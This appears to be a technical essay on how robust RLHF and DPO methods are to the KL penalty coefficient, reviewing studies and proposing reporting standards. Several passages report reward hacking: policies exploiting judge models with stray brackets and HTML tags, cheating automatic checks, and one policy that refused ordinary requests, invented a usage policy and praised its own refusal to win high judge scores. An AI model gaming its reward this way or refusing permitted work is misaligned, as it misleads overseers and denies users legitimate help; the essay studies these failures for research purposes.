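|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling did best |
| Reward | Latest model, mean or lowest score across the rounds' models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters, but the mean and lowest score improved substantially at 160 million |
| Starting policy | The original policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | The original policy was the most robust |

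Pooling the data helped most at KL distances of 50 to 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, first-round policies had negative gold scores, while fourth-round policies that restarted from the original still had positive scores, however the data was combined. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

The value of robustness depends on which policy each round starts from. When each round continued from the previous policy, training could not repair the damage from overoptimization, and the mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Blending the weights improved the average, but badly overoptimized seeds did not recover. When policies carry over between rounds like this, a bad β in one round can lower the score of every later policy, so the loss has to be counted several times in the decision rule. Restarting from the original policy mostly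 limits the damage to one round.

Continuing from a previous policy also weakens the protection β gives. If the penalty measures distance from the new starting point, each round allows the policy to move further from the original, even if β never changes.

Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001 throughout, so their results do not show how well any of these designs tolerates a different β. A mitigation should have to beat pooling the data and restarting from the original policy, which reduced overoptimization without adding a hyperparameter to reinforcement learning, although training the reward model takes longer as the data accumulates. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU, and gold scoring took another 18. Repeating both for five values of β would take about 265 hours per seed, so a design that tolerates different values is attractive to anyone who has to continue from the previous policy.

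### A new domain without a trusted judge

In a new domain, a developer may be unable to tell a good policy from an overoptimized one. The loss can then exceed 100 points, because nobody notices that the starting policy was better. In the example, the baseline's expected loss with a borrowed β rises from 25 to 40. Setting β to twice the best guess lowers it to 24 and takes no extra work. With the mitigation, the expected loss would still be only 8 if its tolerance carries over to the new domain, but the developer can't check this.

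Familiar benchmarks may not reveal how much a method depends on its KL coefficient. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents a method that rewards a model for confidence in its own responses. The KL coefficient had only a limited effect on mathematics benchmarks close to the training data, but the paper calls the KL penalty critical and recommends tuning it carefully for models that must generalize across domains.

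### Training without a KL penalty

If the KL penalty coefficient β does not matter, tolerating a wrong value has no benefit. Some evidence supports this objection. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO against a learned reward model. The model won 48.2% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model when trained without a KL penalty, 46.7% with the standard penalty, and 47.5% with a version of the penalty that never goes below zero.

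Removing the penalty did no harm in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but they tested only one coefficient, 0.02, and reported results after 100 training steps. They also used LoRA, which trained about 0.2% as many weights as the full model contains. They suspect that LoRA itself restrains the policy, but they lacked the hardware to test full fine-tuning.

Ackermann and colleagues' comparison is more useful because they used three kinds of reward. The first three rows below are win rates on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and the others are accuracies on GSM8K. The language model judge had 1.5 billion parameters and could see the correct answer.

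| Reward | Policy size (parameters) | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
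| Language model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With a rule-based correctness check, omitting the penalty was harmless or helpful. When a judge model graded answers to the same problems instead, both policies trained without a penalty had problems. The larger one ended up far worse than its starting model, and the smaller one exploited the judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags.

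How much the KL penalty lowers performance on GSM8K is uncertain, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β there. The effect also depends on how the penalty is implemented. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares ways of adding the penalty at the same β of 0.1, and those with unbiased gradients always beat a biased version that adds a KL estimate directly to the training loss. A finding that the KL penalty hurts performance may therefore apply only to one implementation or coefficient.

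Recent recipes that omit the penalty, such as those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, mostly belong with the rule-based rows. Lambert explains that training for long tasks with tools tends to fail when the policy drifts from the slightly different version that generated its data, and that this is now a greater danger than drift from the starting model. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 limit this drift by ignoring updates on tokens where the two versions disagree too much. These recipes have no β, but they still restrain the policy and have thresholds to set.

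Omitting the penalty is not always safe, though, even when answers are checked automatically. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), researchers trained a model to write database queries. Without a penalty, its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. The model had stopped exploring too soon rather than exploited its reward. A small penalty for the first 80 steps (β = 0.005, then 0.001) prevented this collapse.

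Some automatic checks are also easy to exploit, and a penalty may not help with those. On an arithmetic puzzle task in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), every model trained with ordinary fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning exploited the check in more than 96% of its outputs, whatever the KL coefficient. The paper suggests that cheating solutions can reuse many of the starting model's tokens and patterns, so they add little KL distance.

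*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that the answers a check accepts include both correct answers and exploits. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model's mix of the two, so in general it helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. In one experiment, training was already suppressing exploits, and raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

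Results can also be insensitive to β because every setting fails. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a learned judge that scored responses without reasoning first. They tried β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policy overoptimized in a similar way each time. The choice of β hardly mattered within that range, but it would be wrong to call omitting the penalty safe. A penalty above 0.1, which they did not try, might have worked.

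So the objection holds for many tasks with reliable automatic checks, where a developer can set β to zero or close to it and ignore claims about tolerance. It is much weaker for learned reward models and judges, which most overoptimization mitigations are designed for.

### False security

A method can also look tolerant of hyperparameter changes because the gold model shares the proxy's errors, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their ensembles. A policy trained with a very weak penalty will then appear to have lost no quality.

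Liu and colleagues trained small judges to predict the scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They then trained policies against the small judges without a KL penalty. Judges that scored responses without reasoning first led to severe overoptimization at every judge size. Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, seemed to solve the problem, because the policies' gold scores kept rising.

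The researchers then read 100 outputs from the policy with the highest scores. It consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a usage policy that forbade them and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge kept giving high scores even after the researchers added rules against this pattern to its instructions. A second judge did not expose the trick either. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark.

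A routine test of the judges would not have revealed the risk. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.9 with training on the gold judge's reasoning and 85.1 without it. Yet policies trained against the version without it overoptimized in the usual, visible way, while those trained against the other got undeservedly high scores from the gold judge as well. Their gold scores also rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a sweep with short runs could have ended before the exploit appeared.

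Liu and colleagues did not vary β for the reasoning judges, but the unpenalized policies reached very high gold scores, so β = 0 would probably have looked harmless in a sweep scored by the gold judge.

Defenders of robustness can answer that shared errors distort peak scores too, so the objection counts equally against the claim that the peaks are equal. But hidden losses cancel in the decision rule only if they are the same for both methods, and they may not be. A developer who believes that a mitigation tolerates a weak penalty has less reason to avoid one, and a weak penalty gives the policy more room to find errors that the judges share. In the example of a single run with a borrowed β, the mitigation's 12-point benefit disappears if hidden losses are 12 points larger for its policy than for the baseline's.

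How exposed a method is to shared errors depends on why it tolerates a wrong β. If the policy stays near its starting point even when β is wrong, shared errors have had less chance to grow. If the policy moves far and the gold score stays high, the claim of tolerance depends on the gold model being accurate on responses unlike those the starting policy writes.

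## Reporting a robustness claim and checking one

To decide whether robustness is worth paying for, a developer needs each method's peak score, its likely regret and the cost of tuning it. A paper that reports only its best results doesn't provide these. A paper that calls a method robust to hyperparameters should report the following:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The range of every setting, fixed before the runs | A range chosen afterwards can leave out the values at which the method failed. |
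| Every setting tried, with its score | Readers can then calculate the regret for the size of error they expect to make. |
| Equal tuning budgets, counting pilot runs and extra models | The best of many noisy scores is higher than the best of a few, even if the settings are equally good. |
| The number of gold queries each method used, and their source | A developer can then judge whether the same search would be affordable. |
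| The number of training seeds for each setting | With one seed, a lucky run can change which setting looks best, and so every regret. |
| The peak score and the robustness figure, side by side | A method can lose little at bad settings because it gained little at good ones. |
| A sweep over the new method's own settings | A new setting may need as much care as the one it replaced. |

A robustness claim could report regret at a stated error, a worst-case score or the expected best score for each budget. Whoever makes the claim also has to name the quality measure, because sensitivity to a hyperparameter can depend on the measure used. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO at several values of β. The training curves and validation results looked similar, but scores on MT-Bench,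 a set of multi-turn questions, varied sharply.

### Methods presented as easier to tune

Researchers have presented several variants of DPO as less dependent on tuning. These variants illustrate how researchers support such claims, but they can't show how well a mitigation tolerates a wrong KL coefficient in RLHF, because none of them trains against a separate reward model.

Two of the methods adjust β during training. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, calculate a new coefficient for each batch:

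β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α(M − M₀)]

M is the batch's average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses, M₀ is a running average of that gap, and β₀ is usually 0.1. The coefficient therefore rises when the policy already separates the responses easily. β-DPO also drops some pairs (20% by default), mostly those with unusual gaps.

In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) propose ε-DPO, which chooses β separately for each preference pair. It estimates how strongly the policy would favour the preferred response if β were slightly lower, β/(1 + ε), or slightly higher, β/(1 − ε). If the preference would strengthen steadily as β moved in one direction, ε-DPO uses the β in that direction. The average β across the batch becomes the next starting value.

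Two other methods build on SimPO, which has no reference policy. SimPO's reward is β times a response's average log-probability per token, so β is a reward scale, not a KL coefficient. The preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's by a margin γ. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) removes both β and γ. It exponentiates the two average log-probabilities and maximizes the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's.

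*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference between the two averages by the absolute value of their sum. This cancels β and gives a ratio between −1 and 1. Training pushes the ratio towards a target, ξ, the t-quantile of the starting policy's ratios on the dataset. The recommended t is 0.95 for "low-gap" data, where the paired responses are close in quality, and 0.999 for "high-gap" data.

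In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) add a learned scale for each prompt and a margin that grows with the strength of the rater's preference. They document their hyperparameter searches in much more detail than most papers do, though they do not claim that their method is easier to tune.

| Method | What the researchers varied | Methods in the sweep | Score |
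|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | α from 0.2 to 2.0, and the share of pairs dropped from 10% to 50% | β-DPO, with a fixed β as the case α = 0 | GPT-4 win rate on dialogue |
| ε-DPO | β | ε-DPO and rival ways of relaxing the KL penalty | Win rate on dialogue, judged by PairRM, a model that compares responses |
| SimPER | SimPO's margin γ | SimPO, with SimPER as a fixed comparison | MT-Bench |
| ξ-DPO | The quantile t | ξ-DPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, judged by GPT-4 Turbo |
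| Uncertainty-normalized margins | Learning rate and number of updates | Two versions of the new method | Win rate against one DPO policy, judged by a reward model |

The ε-DPO experiment has the most suitable design because it also varies β for the competing methods. But its purpose was to compare how much quality each method gains for a given KL distance, and a method that does well on that comparison can still lose a lot of quality at a badly chosen β.

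### Varying only the new setting

A sweep over only a method's new settings leaves the baseline's sensitivity unknown.

β-DPO did best with α between 0.6 and 1.0. The best share of pairs to drop was 30% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 50% for a 410-million one. Wu and colleagues call the method insensitive to this share in their main text, but their appendix recommends tuning it for each application.

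Another of their experiments is a better test of robustness. They mixed ordinary preference pairs with high-gap pairs, whose rejected responses came from a weaker source. As the high-gap share rose from 10% to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 50.2% to 29.2%. With the batch-level adjustment of β, it fell from 57.7% to 34.9%. The adjustment raised the win rate at every mixture, but the drop was slightly larger with it (22.8 points) than without it (21.0 points). This is evidence that the adjustment improves performance, but it doesn't show that the adjustment makes DPO more tolerant of changes in the data.

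Khorasani and colleagues report results for all twelve combinations of two versions of their method, three learning rates and two training lengths. Their stated purpose is to describe sensitivity "rather than rank or select configurations". They give every win rate, from 50.0% to 60.3%, with a confidence interval, so readers can see the failures as well as the successes.

With 224 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Twelve equally good configurations with independent errors of that size would differ by nearly 11 points from best to worst, about as much as these do. Chance would probably produce a smaller spread here because all twelve share the same prompts, but the sweep still can't show whether the method is tolerant or moderately sensitive. The sweep also kept the DPO opponent at one setting, so it provides no baseline sensitivity for comparison.

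The configuration in the paper's main table for this dataset has the highest win rate of the twelve. The researchers may not have selected it from this sweep, however, because they had chosen its learning rate earlier on another dataset.

### Baselines at default settings

Wu and colleagues used the usual β = 0.1 unless they noted otherwise, although they found that the best β depends on the data. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered DPO's win rate on ordinary pairs from 42% to 33%. The same change raised its win rate on high-gap pairs from 7% to 31%, according to figures that Fan and colleagues reproduce. A larger β might therefore have recovered some of the performance DPO lost on the mixtures with more high-gap data.

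Khorasani and colleagues tuned on 500 prompts separate from those used for the final results. Their published grids contain nine combinations for the new methods, eight for SimPO and three for β-DPO. They published no grid for plain DPO, the baseline for most of the reported win rates.

The methods also used unequal compute. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the new method trains five auxiliary policies for 150 updates each and then the final policy for another 150, a total of 900 updates. That is enough to train DPO at six settings. The researchers acknowledge that equal budgets for the final policy do not mean equal total compute, and note that several variants can share the auxiliary policies.

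A rerun of someone else's method can also be unfair to it. In the same paper, β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO for an 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset, but 57.6% for a smaller model on another. This may not show extreme fragility, because the rerun and the original seem to use different units for α. The rerun's printed formula multiplies α by a raw difference in log-probabilities, whereas Wu and colleagues first multiply that difference by β₀. With β₀ = 0.05, the rerun's chosen value of 0.2 corresponds to α = 4 in the original units, twice the largest value in the original sweep. Since 0.2 was the smallest value in the new grid, the search never reached the recommended range.

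### Ranges chosen after seeing results

Fan and colleagues report that ξ-DPO beats SimPO's best tuned result on all four of their main datasets, by 1.9 to 3.3 points of length-controlled win rate. They list 24 combinations of β and γ as SimPO's search range, compared with two values of t for their own method. They also call ξ-DPO robust if ξ stays "within a reasonable range". Their results for two datasets show how much depends on that condition:

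| Dataset | t = 0.90 | t = 0.92 | t = 0.95 | t = 0.97 | t = 0.98 | t = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, low-gap | 56.4% | 57.2% | 57.5% | – | – | 19.2% |
| Mistral, high-gap | – | – | 29.3% | 32.4% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

The sensitivity analysis covers t from 0.90 to 0.95 for the low-gap data and from 0.97 to 0.999 for the high-gap data. Every setting in those ranges beat SimPO's best score, which was 55.6% on the low-gap data and 30.2% on the high-gap data. The 19.2% result appears separately, in an appendix, and is below the starting policy's 24.0%.

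Publishing the failures was good practice. But a reader can't tell whether the researchers chose the "reasonable" ranges before they saw those failures. A range chosen in advance for both datasets, such as 0.90 to 0.999, would have included the failures.

The paper treats SimPO less favorably. It illustrates SimPO's sensitivity with a win rate of 3.2% at γ = 6, although the range it lists for tuning γ ends at 1.6. Lowering γ from 3 to 1 changed the win rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

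### Thresholds in place of coefficients

A developer may still have to make the choice that β represented after β is removed from an objective. For ξ-DPO, the developer must decide whether a dataset is low-gap or high-gap. The wrong decision lowered performance by 38.3 points on the Llama data and 3.9 on the Mistral data.

Setting ξ requires choosing a quantile of the initial distribution of ratios, so the distribution alone does not determine ξ, as Fan and colleagues say it does. Their two Llama datasets have nearly the same distribution, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35 and 99th percentiles of 0.60 and 0.64, yet ξ is 0.90 for one and 0.35 for the other. The difference comes from a judgement about the reward model that ranked the responses. They assume that a stronger reward model produces low-gap data. A developer with human preference labels would need another rule for choosing the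 quantile.

ε-DPO still needs an initial β and a step size, ε. If ε is 0.01, halving β takes at least 70 updates, even if every pair favours a lower value. A bad initial β could therefore affect much of a short run. The method of Liao and colleagues replaces a fixed margin with one that varies between a minimum and a maximum, and the developer has to set both.

SimPER has no such threshold. Xiao and colleagues say it has no hyperparameters "in the objective function", but the learning rate and the length of training must still be chosen. The objective also implicitly sets a constant to 1, since one could multiply the average log-probabilities by some other value before exponentiating them. Whether 1 suits most models and datasets has to be tested.

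One rerun suggests it may not. On the Mistral data, Fan and colleagues measured a win rate of 24.3% for SimPER and 30.2% for SimPO. However, they trained SimPER with the learning rate they used for ξ-DPO, so a search over learning rates might have narrowed the gap.

### A claim rewritten

The claim that ξ-DPO is robust within a reasonable range can be replaced by one that a reader can check. The published figures allow this for the low-gap Llama data, where the paper gives one score for each of four values of t. They do not allow a comparison of regret with SimPO, because the paper gives only SimPO's best score there. The number of gold queries follows from the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2. The rewritten claim is:

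*In four reported runs on the low-gap Llama 3 data, ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rate peaked at 57.5% with t = 0.95, and was 1.1 points lower at t = 0.90 and 38.3 points lower at t = 0.999, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo in 3,220 comparisons on the same prompts as the headline result.*
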